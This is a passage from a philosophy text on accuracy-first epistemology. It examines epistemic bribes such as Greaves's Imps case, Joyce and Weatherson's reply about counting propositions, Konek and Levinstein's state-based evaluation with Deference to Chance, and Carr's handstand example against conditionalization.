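Embezzlement has the structure of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about practical choice. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing £1,000. A very reliable predictor has put £1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. People who take only the opaque box nearly always get £1 million. But the £1 million is already either in the box or not, and in both cases taking both boxes yields £1,000 more.

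For Charlie, being right about her colleague's guilt corresponds to the £1,000, and having reliable files corresponds to the £1 million. If she is certain he is guilty, he will have predicted it and scrambled the files. She can then do no better than credence 1/2 in each of the ten statements, which gives a Brier score of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain he is innocent, she is wrong about him, which adds 1 to her Brier score, but the files are intact and she can be right about all ten statements. According to the evidential theory, she should therefore disbelieve in his guilt, just as one should take only the opaque box.

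But disbelieving in his guilt would not restore scrambled files. Whether or not the files are scrambled, moving from certainty of innocence to certainty of guilt lowers her inaccuracy score by 1 and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. So the causal theory tells her to believe what her conclusive evidence shows. Philosophers still disagree about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, but the evidential answer seems harder to defend here. Charlie would be denying something she has conclusive evidence for, only because the denial is a sign that the files are intact.

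### Why the causal theory wavers about arrogance

The causal theory does worse with Arrogance. Suppose the man expects to end up with credence 0.2 that he is arrogant. Given his view of arrogant people, this is evidence that he is arrogant, so his present credence is 0.8. Under the causal formula, which treats his character as fixed, he should therefore adopt 0.8. But once he expects to adopt 0.8, he has evidence that he is modest, and his present credence that he is arrogant drops to 0.2. Under the formula he should now adopt 0.2, the credence he first expected to end up with.

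Alice swung between 0.9 and 0.1 in the same way, but her changes of mind altered her prospects, whereas the man's alter only his evidence. The problem has a practical counterpart called Psychopath Button. A woman can press a button that kills every psychopath. She would like to kill them, but she cares more about staying alive, and she is convinced that only a psychopath would press the button. While she thinks she isn't a psychopath, pressing looks like a good idea. Once she decides to press, she has reason to think that pressing would kill her.

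The deliberational theory deals with this by identifying where the man's reasoning could settle. If his credence is anything other than 1/2, the fact that he has it gives him reason to change it. If it is 1/2, that fact is evidence that he is as likely to be arrogant as not, so he can keep it. The theory also improves on the plain causal verdict about Charlie. She should realise that if she is certain of her colleague's guilt, the files are scrambled, and so she should have credence 1/2 in each statement. Greaves concludes that this variant of the causal theory handles most of her cases well, with the exception of Imps.

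### Emily and the ten children

Let y be Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her, which is true. Her squared error about that child is (1 − y)². Each of the others comes out with chance 1 − y/2, and since Emily knows this, her best credence in each is the same number. When someone's credence equals the chance c, her expected squared error is c(1 − c), which here is (1 − y/2)(y/2), or y/2 − y²/4. For all ten children it comes to 5y − 2.5y². Adding the error about the visible child gives the total that Konek and Levinstein derive:

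(1 − y)² + 5y − 2.5y² = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

| Credence in the visible child | Chance that each other child comes out | Expected total inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 2.485 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.285 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total keeps falling as y goes from 1 to 0. If Emily believes what she sees, she can only guess about the ten, but if she denies that the child in front of her is there, she is completely wrong about one thing and exactly right about ten. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, since Emily gains accuracy on many propositions in return for believing one against her evidence.

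With n children in the summerhouse, the total inaccuracy is 1 + (n/4 − 1)(2y − y²). When n is less than 4, the first bracket is negative and honesty is best. With three children, for instance, honesty gives an inaccuracy of 0.75 and the bribe gives 1. When n is exactly 4, the total is 1 whatever Emily believes. When n is more than 4, taking the bribe in full is better than honesty or any compromise. The bribe always gives an inaccuracy of 1 and honesty gives n/4, so with 100 children Emily would have an inaccuracy of 25 if she believed her eyes.

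On all three theories, Emily should take the bribe. The evidential theory gave the wrong answer about Charlie because it credited her with good news that she did not cause, but Emily does cause the children to come out. Further deliberation does not change this, because she knows the rule the children follow from the start and learns nothing new about it by making up her mind.

The probability axioms do not forbid the bribe either. Someone who is certain that the visible child is absent and the other ten are outside has coherent credences, because she is certain of a single, fully described, logically possible world. But Emily's credences contradict her evidence. Caie's opponents could at least object that his recommended credences broke a familiar rule, but a rule against Emily's would have to mention what she can see. Konek and Levinstein arrive at such a rule by evaluating the belief state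 itself and ignoring its effects.

### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson reply that Greaves counts too few propositions. She scores Emily on eleven, but someone with coherent credences in those eleven is also committed to credences in their combinations, such as "both of the first two summerhouse children are outside". Taking the bribe makes Emily less accurate about some combinations. One is that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. An honest Emily has credence 1/2 in this proposition, which equals its chance, while the bribed Emily has credence 0 in it even though it is true. The bribed Emily is more accurate about other combinations. For example, she is certain that the first two summerhouse children will both come out, and she is right, while an honest Emily has credence 1/4 that they will.

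To find out which kind wins, Joyce and Weatherson score every combination of the eleven propositions. Each of the eleven is true or false, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible worlds. Each set of worlds corresponds to one proposition, which is true if the actual world is in the set, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions.

All eleven children are outside, but the bribed Emily is certain of a world in which only the ten are. A proposition can be true in both worlds, in neither, only in the actual one, or only in the imagined one, and each group contains the same number of propositions. Her credences are exactly right for propositions that are true in both worlds or in neither, and completely wrong for the rest. Her error is therefore 0 for half of the propositions and 1 for the other half, which averages to 1/2. Joyce and Weatherson prove that no coherent person can have a worse Brier score.

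An honest Emily's credences equal the chances. If a proposition has chance c, her expected squared error about it is c(1 − c), which is at most 1/4, so her expected average over any collection of propositions is also at most 1/4. The exact average over all of them is 1023/4096, or about 0.2498. Adding children does not help the briber, because certainty in a false world scores 1/2 and honesty scores less than 1/4 for any number of children.

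The result holds for more than squared-error scores. Joyce and Weatherson prove that honesty scores better on any proper score that is a sum over propositions and meets three conditions: it improves as a credence gets closer to the truth, it doesn't depend on what a proposition is about, and it treats a proposition and its negation alike.

Joyce and Weatherson also give an everyday reason for scoring a wider range of propositions. Bojan, a weather forecaster, gives a 0% chance of rain for every day of a week. His colleague Ankita is sure that one storm will come, with a 75% chance of it arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance of it arriving on Thursday. It comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan has an error of 1 on Thursday and 0 on every other day, while Ankita has 0.5625 on each of Wednesday and Thursday, or 1.125 in all. Bojan's total is lower even though he missed the storm. Adding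 the question "will there be a storm this week?" raises his total to 2 and leaves hers at 1.125. Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that meteorologists commonly score rain forecasts day by day, so Greaves's way of counting is not eccentric.

### Bribes that still pay

Joyce and Weatherson's theorem covers only bribes that require certainty in a fully specified falsehood, but they suspect that smaller departures from the evidence will often still improve accuracy. Emily's case is an example. Suppose she lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4 rather than 0. Each of the others then comes out with chance 0.8, and she sets her credences to match. Averaged over all 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions, her expected inaccuracy is about 0.2485, compared with 0.2498 if she follows her evidence. The gain is small, but an accuracy-first philosopher who averages over all propositions, as Joyce and Weatherson do,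 must still tell Emily that she would be more accurate if she thought the child in front of her was probably not there.

The gain is small partly because the measure gives every combination equal weight. If Emily had credence 1/2 in all eleven children, including the one she can see, her average would be 0.2499. Seeing the child improves her score by only about 0.0001, roughly a tenth of what she gains by lowering her credence to 0.4. The few simple propositions that Emily might care about have little effect on her score because long disjunctions vastly outnumber them. Joyce and Weatherson allow that she might have practical reasons to care more about the simple ones, but deny that these could be epistemic reasons. I find that hard to accept without further argument, since equal weighting is also a choice.

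Joyce and Weatherson describe a simpler bribe that their theorem does not cover. Ankita has credence 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another, and knows that these are the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the chance of the second proposition becomes 1, and she can be certain of it. Her average inaccuracy over all combinations of the two propositions falls from about 0.15 to about 0.05. Joyce and Weatherson reply that it may be impossible to accept such a bribe knowingly, and that accepting it strikes us as less outrageous than denying that there is a child in plain view. The second point seems right, but even if accepting the bribe is less outrageous, the theory still recommends it.

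Changing the measure of accuracy does not eliminate bribes either. Konek and Levinstein observe that Greaves's original bribe improves expected accuracy only on some measures, but that for any measure one can construct a case in which a bribe does so. The logarithmic score is a good test, because it gives Emily an infinite penalty if she is certain that the child is absent. Her expected penalty for honesty, summed over the eleven propositions, is about 6.9. Lowering her credence in the visible child to 0.05 and matching her other credences to the new chances reduces it to about 4.2. So the logarithmic score rules out complete denial but still favours something close to it.

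Joyce and Weatherson also reply that the rule they defend is to have the credences that best track the truth now. They don't defend believing a falsehood today in order to be more accurate tomorrow. In their terms, a person's credences should constitute being accurate, not merely cause it. This reply applies to Greaves's example because the children come out only after a minute.

But a bribe can work without causing anything. Suppose someone tossed ten coins this morning and Emily has not seen how they landed. For each coin, take the proposition "this coin landed heads, or Emily's credence in the visible child is at most 0.4". If she believes her eyes, each proposition is true only if its coin landed heads, so her best credence in each is 1/2. If her credence in the child is 0.4, all ten are already true, and she can be certain of them. Counting every combination, she is then off by 0.6 on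 half of the propositions and by nothing on the others, so her average inaccuracy is 0.18, well below the 0.2498 she gets by believing her eyes. Neither counting more propositions nor insisting on present accuracy removes this bribe.

### Evidence as a side-constraint

Greaves takes cases like Imps to support the view that promoting accuracy is fundamentally different from what we ordinarily call rational belief. An accuracy-first philosopher then has three options. The first is to accept that Emily should take the bribe and treat our contrary intuition as a mistake. This keeps the theory simple, but the programme was appealing because it explained rules that people already accepted, such as coherence and proportioning belief to evidence. If it now contradicts one of those rules, its support for the others seems less convincing. The second option is to keep the intuition about Emily and conclude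 that rational belief is not a matter of promoting accuracy at all. The third is to keep accuracy as the goal but limit how people may pursue it.

One such limit would treat the evidence as a side-constraint. In ethics, a side-constraint is a restriction that holds however much good one could do by breaking it. Many people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. For belief, the constraint would be that people should seek accuracy only among credences that fit their evidence, including evidence about what having those credences would cause.

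This gives the intuitive answer in Imps, where Emily must have credence 1 in the child she sees and 1/2 in each of the others. It also works for Charlie, for Alice and for the man who wonders if he is arrogant. But in these four cases the evidence permits exactly one answer, so the goal of accuracy makes no difference. It makes a difference only in Leap, where any credence fits the evidence. There it requires Bob to be certain one way or the other, which is the verdict people are least sure of.

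The larger problem is that the programme must give up part of its ambition. Accuracy was supposed to explain why people should follow their evidence. If following the evidence is a separate rule that limits the pursuit of accuracy, accuracy cannot explain it, and at least one basic rule of rational belief has another source. A probabilist could then ask why coherence needs to be justified by accuracy when the duty to follow the evidence does not.

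That other source might be a general ban on sacrificing accuracy about one proposition to gain it elsewhere, the kind of trade-off to which Berker (2013) objects, but a complete ban would also undermine the accuracy argument for coherence. When Bojan had credence 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, he should, according to the accuracy argument, have moved to 0.5 in each. Whether or not it rains, that move makes one of his credences less accurate in order to improve the total. Joyce and Weatherson point out that if such trade-offs are always wrong, Bojan can reject the argument for that reason. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, adds that the usual motivation for a ban, an analogy between separate propositions and separate persons, does not support one. Sacrificing one person for others overrides someone with a life of her own, and it is hard to find anything comparable in a proposition.

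Andow (2023), in *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant's formula of humanity*, instead models the rules of belief on Kant's principle that we should never treat humanity merely as a means. He argues that this forbids the objectionable trade-offs without adding a prohibition just for that purpose. If this works, the constraint is no longer arbitrary, but it rests on respect for persons rather than accuracy.

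The constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. In Threshold Promotion, no credence equals the chance it produces, so none fits the evidence that Alice would have if she held it. If she may seek accuracy only among credences that fit, she has none to choose from.

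## Konek and Levinstein: judging the state of belief, not its effects

A side-constraint would stop Emily from taking the bribe, but accuracy would then no longer explain why she should respect her evidence. Konek and Levinstein try to reach the same verdict without one. They accept Greaves's arithmetic and agree that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good, but they disagree with her about what to evaluate. Greaves, like Caie, evaluates the act of adopting credences by how accurate the person would then be, while Konek and Levinstein evaluate the state of having those credences by how well they fit the world as it is, including any effects the credences have already had on it.

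### The shopping list and the detective

Their argument starts from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what she thinks he is buying. If he wanted butter but comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would hardly correct it. But if the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in her record, and she can correct it by changing the word.

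Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A desire, like the list, sets a standard for the world to meet, while a belief, like the detective's record, has to meet a standard set by the world. Some treat this as a psychological claim. Michael Smith, for instance, held that a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it, while a desire tends to persist and to move the person to satisfy it. Konek and Levinstein follow Anscombe in treating it as a claim about value. An action is good to the extent that it makes the world satisfy the person's desires. A belief is good to the extent that it is accurate, and causing its own accuracy does not make it any better.

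Their most extreme example is God's belief that there is light. If there is no light yet, the belief has no epistemic value, even if it is about to cause the light. Once the light exists, the belief is valuable because it is accurate, and its role in producing the light does not add to that value.

### The two formulas

Konek and Levinstein use one general rule for acts and states alike: a rational person prefers whichever option she estimates to be more valuable. The difference lies in how they measure value. For an act A, its value at a world w is

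[p(w‖A) / p(w)] · u(w)

Here p(w) is the person's present credence that w is the actual world, p(w‖A) is the probability she thinks w would have if she did A, and u(w) is how much she desires w. The fraction p(w‖A)/p(w) measures how much the act helps to bring w about. Suppose she gives a world probability 0.3, thinks that acting would raise this to 0.4, and puts its desirability at 10. The act's value at that world is then (0.4/0.3) × 10, or about 13.3. To estimate the act's overall value, she multiplies its value at each world by p(w) and adds up the results. The p(w) cancels out, leaving Σ p(w‖A) · u(w). This is a standard formula of causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is a sign of.

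For a set of credences q, the value at a world is just −I(q, w), where I is inaccuracy. There is no fraction, because helping to bring a world about is not part of what makes a state of belief good. The two evaluations therefore use different probabilities:

| | Evaluating the state | Evaluating the act |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the evaluation | having credences q | coming to have credences q |
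| Value at world w | −I(q, w) | −[p(w‖q) / p(w)] · I(q, w) |
| Quantity to minimize | Σ p(w) · I(q, w) | Σ p(w‖q) · I(q, w) |

Suppose Emily believes her eyes, so she has credence 1 in the visible child and 1/2 in each of the other ten. She considers the bribed state, with credence 0 in the visible child and 1 in each of the others. The act evaluation is based on what would happen if she adopted that state. All ten would come out, and her inaccuracy would be 1, lower than her present 2.5. The state evaluation is based on the chances as they are now. Each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, so being certain of all ten has an expected error of 5, and credence 0 in the visible child adds 1. The total for the bribed state is 6, compared with 2.5 for her own.

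When credences don't affect the facts, p(w‖q) equals p(w), so the two formulas agree. This holds in nearly all situations, which may be why early accuracy arguments did not distinguish the formulas.

The formula for states is the simplest that Greaves considered, and she rejected it partly because its ranking depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Konek and Levinstein reply that the other formulas depend on this too. Someone who is certain of X expects no error if we score her on X alone, but expects some if we also score her on a proposition she is unsure about. They argue that the correct division is the finest one the person can make, because accuracy-first epistemology is about the value of a person's whole state of belief, and only a complete list of truths and falsehoods determines how accurate that state is.

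### Deference to Chance

Greaves's more serious objection is that the formula always favours a coherent person's present credences. Suppose Emily takes the bribe. She is now certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten are outside, so her expected inaccuracy by her own credences is 0. Applying the formula for states mechanically therefore reveals no fault in her credences.

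Konek and Levinstein therefore distinguish a person's expected value for a quantity from her best estimate of it. The two are normally the same, but they can differ when she has knowingly departed from the chances. The Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule, requires people to match their credences to the chances when they know them. Konek and Levinstein add a rule, Deference to Chance, for someone who has broken it. If she is certain that the chances give a different expected inaccuracy for a state of belief than her own credences do, her best estimate should be the figure that the chances give.

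The chances in question take into account Emily's evidence, which includes the child she can see and her own credences, since Konek and Levinstein assume throughout that people can tell what their credences are. Once she has taken the bribe, all eleven children have chance 1 of being outside. Given those chances, her own state has an inaccuracy of 1, and a state with credence 1 in every child has an inaccuracy of 0, so she ought to prefer the second state. The bribed Emily is therefore irrational according to Konek and Levinstein, who count someone as epistemically irrational exactly if she prefers some other state to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence.

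If she came to believe in the visible child, the chance for each of the others would drop to 1/2, so she couldn't move to the state she ought to prefer and have its perfect accuracy. Konek and Levinstein see no difficulty here, because they take epistemic rationality to be about which belief states a person should or should not be in, not about what she should do. Their account gives practical guidance only indirectly, by identifying the states that a rational person could end up in.

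### What the account permits

For a single proposition with response function f, we can derive the verdicts all at once. If a person's credence is x, the chance is f(x). By that chance, the expected Brier score of a rival credence y is

f(x)(1 − f(x)) + (y − f(x))²

Only the second term depends on y, and it is smallest when y = f(x). So she ought to prefer the chance that her present credence produces. Her present credence is permitted exactly when it equals that chance, that is, when it is a fixed point of f. The act evaluation instead selects the credence with the lowest expected score once adopted, which need not be a fixed point.

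| Case | Chance when the credence is x | Permitted by the state evaluation | Best by the act evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imps (the visible child) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leap | x | any credence | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The milder boss | 1 − x/2 | 2/3 | 5/8 |

In Imps, the act evaluation also takes account of the other ten children. Konek and Levinstein imagine a series of Emilys who each have a different credence in the visible child and whose credences in the others match the resulting chances. The Emily with credence 0.8 in the visible child has credence 0.6 in each of the others and an expected inaccuracy of 2.44. She ought to prefer credence 1 in the visible child and 0.6 in each of the others, because the expected inaccuracy of that state, by the same chances, is 2.40. Only the Emily with credence 1 in the visible child has no better state to prefer, even though her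 expected inaccuracy of 2.5 is the highest in the series. Whether a person is rational therefore depends on whether some other state would fit her circumstances better, not on how inaccurate she is.

Konek and Levinstein can explain why Greaves had conflicting intuitions about Imps and Leap. In Leap, the intuition that Bob should be certain comes from evaluating the act, since only certainty can match the truth perfectly. The intuition that any credence will do comes from evaluating the state, since each credence matches the chance it produces. Konek and Levinstein accept the second intuition, whereas the side-constraint in the previous section required Bob to be certain. Their answer seems more natural, because it would be strange to call Bob irrational for thinking he has an even chance when he does have one.

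In Promotion, both evaluations favour 1/2, but Konek and Levinstein point out that they do so for different reasons. If Alice's credence is 0.9, her chance of promotion is 0.1. Given that chance, her credence has an expected score of 0.73, while 1/2 would score 0.25 and 0.1 would score 0.09. So she ought to prefer 0.1, and the account doesn't recommend 1/2 to her. It singles out 1/2 only as the credence that someone could have without being obliged to prefer another.

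The milder boss shows that the agreement in Promotion is a coincidence of the numbers. Alice's chance is now 1 − x/2, so only a credence of 2/3 equals the chance it produces. But her expected score from adopting credence x is 1 − 2.5x + 2x², which is lowest at x = 5/8, where it is about 0.219, compared with about 0.222 at 2/3. Adopting 5/8 would make her chance 0.6875, so her credence would be slightly wrong. But an outcome with a chance further from 1/2 is easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error. This is an epistemic bribe involving only one proposition. On Konek and Levinstein's account she must refuse it, because someone who has credence 0.625 and knows that the chance is 0.6875 ought to prefer 0.6875.

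The account also deals with the bribes that Joyce and Weatherson's method of counting does not rule out. If Emily lowers her credence in the visible child only to 0.4, she still knows that the child is there, and a state that raised this credence and left the others alone would fit better. Emily makes the ten propositions about this morning's coins true at once by having credence 0.4 in the visible child, but given that they are true, the best state is to be certain of them and of the child too. When Ankita raises her credence in one proposition from 0.9 to 0.91 to make another certain, she knows that the first has a chance of 0.9, so she ought to prefer a credence of 0.9 in it. None of these verdicts depends on how many propositions we count or how large the bribe is.

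### Why the effects do not count

Konek and Levinstein argue that the act evaluation is practical, and that the state evaluation is the one that matters for epistemic rationality. The act evaluation is what causal decision theory would recommend to someone who cared only about accuracy. Such a person could evaluate any action in the same way, since building the Large Hadron Collider, reading her sister's diary or choosing a breakfast cereal might all affect the accuracy of her credences. Nobody is epistemically irrational for respecting her sister's privacy, even if the diary would have corrected many of her beliefs. They think the same is true of adopting credences, considered as an action. Emily faces a familiar kind of conflict between practical and epistemic rationality, like someone who would be happier believing that a partner is faithful but has evidence that he isn't.

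They also doubt that there is a well-defined act to evaluate. Suppose Emily can adopt the same credences by either of two mental processes. If she uses the first, the ten children respond to her credence as before, but if she uses the second, each child comes out with chance 1/2 whatever she believes. Her accuracy then depends on which process she uses, so "adopting these credences" is too vague a description to score.

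These arguments show that the act evaluation isn't special to belief, but not that the effects of having a belief are irrelevant to whether it is rational. Caie's appeal to Moore's paradox ("It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining") seemed to show that they are relevant, but the state evaluation can also explain why nobody should believe such a sentence. If I believed it, I could tell that it was false, and a state in which I rejected it would fit the facts better. Konek and Levinstein require people to use everything they know about how their credences influence the world, and deny only that people must exploit that influence to become more accurate. So Moore's paradox doesn't favour Caie's rule over theirs.

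Konek and Levinstein call their account fully consequentialist, because facts about what is epistemically good determine which states are rational. Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, calls it "distinctively non-consequentialist". He is discussing the view that people should have whichever credences would, as far as they can tell, do most to achieve the epistemic good, and by that standard he is right. An ethical theory that judged actions by how well they suited existing circumstances and ignored their effects would be an unusual form of consequentialism.

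### Socks, pills and the goal of accuracy

The classification matters because accuracy-first epistemology was supposed to explain the rules of belief as good ways to be accurate. On Konek and Levinstein's account, Emily may not adopt the credences that she knows would make her most accurate in Imps. They consider the objection, which they associate with Carr, that their account can therefore no longer explain the rules in this way.

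They reply with an analogy. A man wants to buy his partner a birthday present that matches her desires. He could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or he could pay attention to her and buy what she seems to want most. Unless he already knows what she wants, the pill will probably produce a better match. But it is a bad way to choose presents, because a good present fits the desires she already has. Konek and Levinstein likewise hold that the rules of belief are good means to accuracy "in the right way", by fitting credences to the world rather than the other way around.

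The analogy does show that producing a closer match isn't always a better way of pursuing one. But the pill is wrong partly because it drugs the partner and disregards what she cares about. Gentler ways of changing someone's desires can be good ways to give. A man who buys opera tickets and plays his wife the music for a month beforehand has not missed the point of a present. And in Imps, Emily wouldn't be ignoring anyone's wishes, since the ten children can come out or stay in as they please.

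Konek and Levinstein's theory of value also faces a difficulty. They measure the epistemic value of a state at a world by its accuracy at that world. Emily's state has a value of −1 if she takes the bribe and an expected value of −2.5 if she refuses, so by their measure she is better off epistemically for having been irrational. They can coherently reply that rationality depends on comparing states within one set of circumstances. But this reply makes accuracy more a standard for assessing a state, as it is for the detective's record, than a goal that people reach by following the rules. Where beliefs don't change what is true, the difference has no practical effect, and coherence remains a means to accuracy in the ordinary sense.

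In return, evaluating the state of belief makes sense of the dominance theorem's central comparison, which is how well different credences fit the same fixed world. Caie considers this comparison irrelevant if adopting the better credences would change the world, whereas Konek and Levinstein consider it the comparison that matters.

### Whether evidence comes in by the back door

Without Deference to Chance, the account gives no grounds for objecting to the bribed Emily, so it matters what justifies that principle. Her attitudes conflict, because she has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her but is certain that the chance of a child being there is 1. It is hard to imagine being in this state, but Konek and Levinstein's verdict requires it. She comes out perfectly accurate if we estimate inaccuracy from her credence about the child, but badly inaccurate if we estimate it from what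 she knows about the chance. Deference to Chance requires us to use the second attitude, which is the one her evidence supports.

Konek and Levinstein argue that accuracy itself justifies this choice. Their argument, modelled on Richard Pettigrew's argument for the Principal Principle, applies dominance to estimates. If a person's estimate of a state's inaccuracy differs from the figure that all the possible chance functions agree on, then changing it to that figure would increase her expected accuracy according to every one of them. But these chances are conditional on her evidence. Emily's evidence includes the child she can see, so the chances assign 1 to that child's presence. If Emily set aside what she can see, the argument would give her no reason to correct her estimate. So it seems to explain why she should follow the chances once she has taken her evidence into account, but not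 why she should take it into account.

Deference to Chance also fails if an imp rewards Emily for being wrong about the chances themselves. Suppose the ten children will come out only if she is certain both that there is no child in front of her and that the chance of one is 0. If she complies, her state is perfectly accurate according to both her credences and her beliefs about chance, so the principle gives her no reason to prefer another. Konek and Levinstein concede in a footnote that the principle gets such cases wrong, and say only that it is correct for the kind of case they discuss.

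It doesn't apply to all of Greaves's cases either. The man who wonders whether he is arrogant already has a settled character, so there is no chance between 0 and 1 for him to know and defer to. If his credence is 0.2, his reason for moving to 0.8 is that his credence is evidence about his character.

Konek and Levinstein could handle both cases with the other part of their definition, under which people are irrational if they ought to prefer another state "given their evidence". The thoroughly deceived Emily can still see the child, and the man knows what his opinion of himself indicates. But this answer relies directly on evidence, as Greaves's side-constraint did. Accuracy determines how a person should assess states once it is settled what she has reason to think the world is like, but accuracy alone does not seem to settle what she has reason to think. This is less of an objection if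 accuracy-first philosophers can justify the rules of evidence separately, by arguments that hold the world fixed as the state evaluation allows. Still, the state evaluation alone can't justify those rules.

### Campbell-Moore's criterion

Campbell-Moore reaches a similar view from Annie's self-referential sentence, which is true if and only if her credence in it is below 1/2. She agrees with Konek and Levinstein that the state is what matters, and regards the odd consequences of Caie's rule as further support. Her own question is how to assess rival credences from the standpoint of those a person has now. Suppose that Annie has credence 1/3 in P and 2/3 in not-P. There are three candidates for the best credences:

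- Caie's rule favours (1/2, 1), the least inaccurate pair if she adopted it.
- If she works out expected inaccuracy from her present credences in the usual way, her own pair (1/3, 2/3) comes out best, because she is coherent and the score is strictly proper.
- If she uses the fact that her present credence in P is 1/3, she can tell that P is true, and the best pair is (1, 0).

Campbell-Moore chooses the last. To show why the usual calculation is inadequate, she describes Sophie, who is certain that a coin has landed tails. Sophie is also certain that she has credence 1 in heads and credence 1 in not-heads. She is wrong about her credence in heads, which is really 0, but her credences about the coin and about herself are jointly coherent, so she is faultless by the usual calculation. An introspective person like Annie knows what her credences are. When they settle everything that matters,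 she also knows which world is actual, and Campbell-Moore thinks Annie should then care only about her accuracy at that world.

Campbell-Moore notes that this criterion has the same structure as Deference to Chance. In both, a person lets what she knows about her situation override the calculation from her credences. When a credence settles whether a sentence is true, the chance is 0 or 1 and the two methods give the same answer. Both methods also remove most of the strange requirements that Campbell-Moore found in Caie's rule. From any starting point, the best credences for such sentences are their truth values, so they are coherent and never negative, are the same for equivalent sentences, and don't depend on which reasonable measure of inaccuracy one prefers.

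The accounts differ when a person is uncertain. Konek and Levinstein use known chances, which suits Emily, Bob and Alice. Campbell-Moore instead represents this uncertainty as a set of weighted possible situations, and the person's credences in each situation determine which sentences are true there. Suppose Annie gives weight 0.7 to a situation in which her credence in P is 0.3, and weight 0.3 to one in which it is 0.8. P is true in the first and false in the second, so the credence with the lowest estimated inaccuracy is 0.7. This allows for people who are unsure of their own credences, whom Konek and Levinstein exclude by assuming self-knowledge. But Campbell-Moore takes the situations and their weights as given rather than deriving them from accuracy, so her criterion leaves the same thing unexplained as theirs.

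They also differ in how they treat Annie's failure to settle on a state of belief. Once she has moved to (1, 0), P is false and she should prefer (0, 1), but if she moves there, P is true again. For Konek and Levinstein, each of these states is irrational because she ought to prefer another. Campbell-Moore focuses more on the moves. Each is the best revision of the previous state, and together they form a never-ending sequence like those some logicians use to analyse the liar paradox. A later chapter, *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, explores indeterminate states of belief, some of which do not undermine themselves, as a way to avoid such sequences.

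## Carr and Berker: doubts that accuracy is a goal to pursue

Konek and Levinstein want a person to know how her credences influence the world, but they give her no credit for accuracy she gains through that influence. Jennifer Carr thinks that rules of this kind don't treat accuracy as a goal, and that the standard accuracy arguments never did either, despite what their defenders wrote. In her main example, pursuing accuracy conflicts with the usual rule for learning from evidence.

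### Learning about the handstand

That rule is conditionalization. When a person learns something, her new credence in a proposition should equal her old credence in it given what she learned. For example, someone who draws a card from a full pack has credence 1/4 that it is a heart and 1/2 that it is red. If she learns that it is red, she should divide 1/4 by 1/2 and adopt credence 1/2 that it is a heart. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued that, whatever coherent credences a person starts with, planning to update this way uniquely maximizes expected accuracy as calculated from those credences.

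Carr imagines a yoga student whose perfectly reliable teacher tells her that her chance of managing a handstand will equal whatever credence in success she now adopts. Bob's leap across the chasm had the same structure, but Carr's case includes the moment when the student learns this rule. Before the lesson, she thought it as likely that the rule was true and she would succeed as that the rule was true and she would fail. Her credence in success given the rule was therefore 1/2, so by conditionalization she should now adopt 1/2.

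As in Bob's case, though, a credence of 1/2 would score 0.25 and certainty either way would score 0. Under both the causal and the evidential theories, she should therefore be certain, which violates conditionalization.

A defender of both rules could answer that the student's old credences were at fault. If rationality required her to be certain about the handstand given the teacher's rule, conditionalization would make her certain too, and the conflict would disappear. Carr gives three reasons to reject this answer:

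- The student might have excellent evidence, from her own past or from neuroscientists who have scanned her brain, that she is the kind of person who will be unsure in this situation. She would then have good reason to think that the handstand could go either way.
- What the teacher said doesn't favour success over failure, and a credence of 1/2 doesn't either.
- It would be very odd for one body of evidence to support complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

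Carr concludes that believing what the evidence supports and aiming at accurate beliefs are different things, though they nearly always coincide.

One might try to reconcile them by scoring credences on their distance from the chance instead of the truth. Every credence would then be perfect in the student's case, including 1/2. But Carr imagines another case, in which a credence of 0.79 makes the chance 0.79, and any other credence makes the chance differ from it by 0.5. Adopting 0.79 would give a perfect score, yet nothing in the evidence seems to support it. Konek and Levinstein's account also singles out 0.79, as the only fixed point, but they would say only that someone who has this credence has no reason to abandon it.

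### Two meanings of expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace made no mathematical mistake, but they calculated a different quantity, which Carr calls nonconsequentialist expected accuracy. Let p be a person's old credences and E be the set of worlds that her new evidence leaves open. In terms of inaccuracy, the formula for a set of credences q is

Σ p(w) · I(q, w), summed over the worlds w in E

For each world in E, p(w) equals p(E) · p(w | E), so the sum is p(E) times the expected inaccuracy of q, calculated with her conditional credences. Since those credences are coherent, this expected inaccuracy is lowest on any strictly proper score when q equals them. Conditionalizing therefore always minimizes the sum. But like Konek and Levinstein's formula for states, this formula leaves out any difference that adopting q would make.

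| Credence in success | Score if she succeeds | Score if she fails | Average, with each outcome weighted 1/2 | Score if she adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Credence 1/2 has the best average score, but certainty has the best score that the student would actually get. Carr argues that the averages can't be the expected inaccuracy of the student's own credences. If a person knows the value of a quantity, her expectation of it should equal that value. The student knows that credence 1 would score 0 if she had it, but its average is 0.5. The 0.5 comes entirely from the case where she is certain of success but fails, which the teacher's rule excludes.

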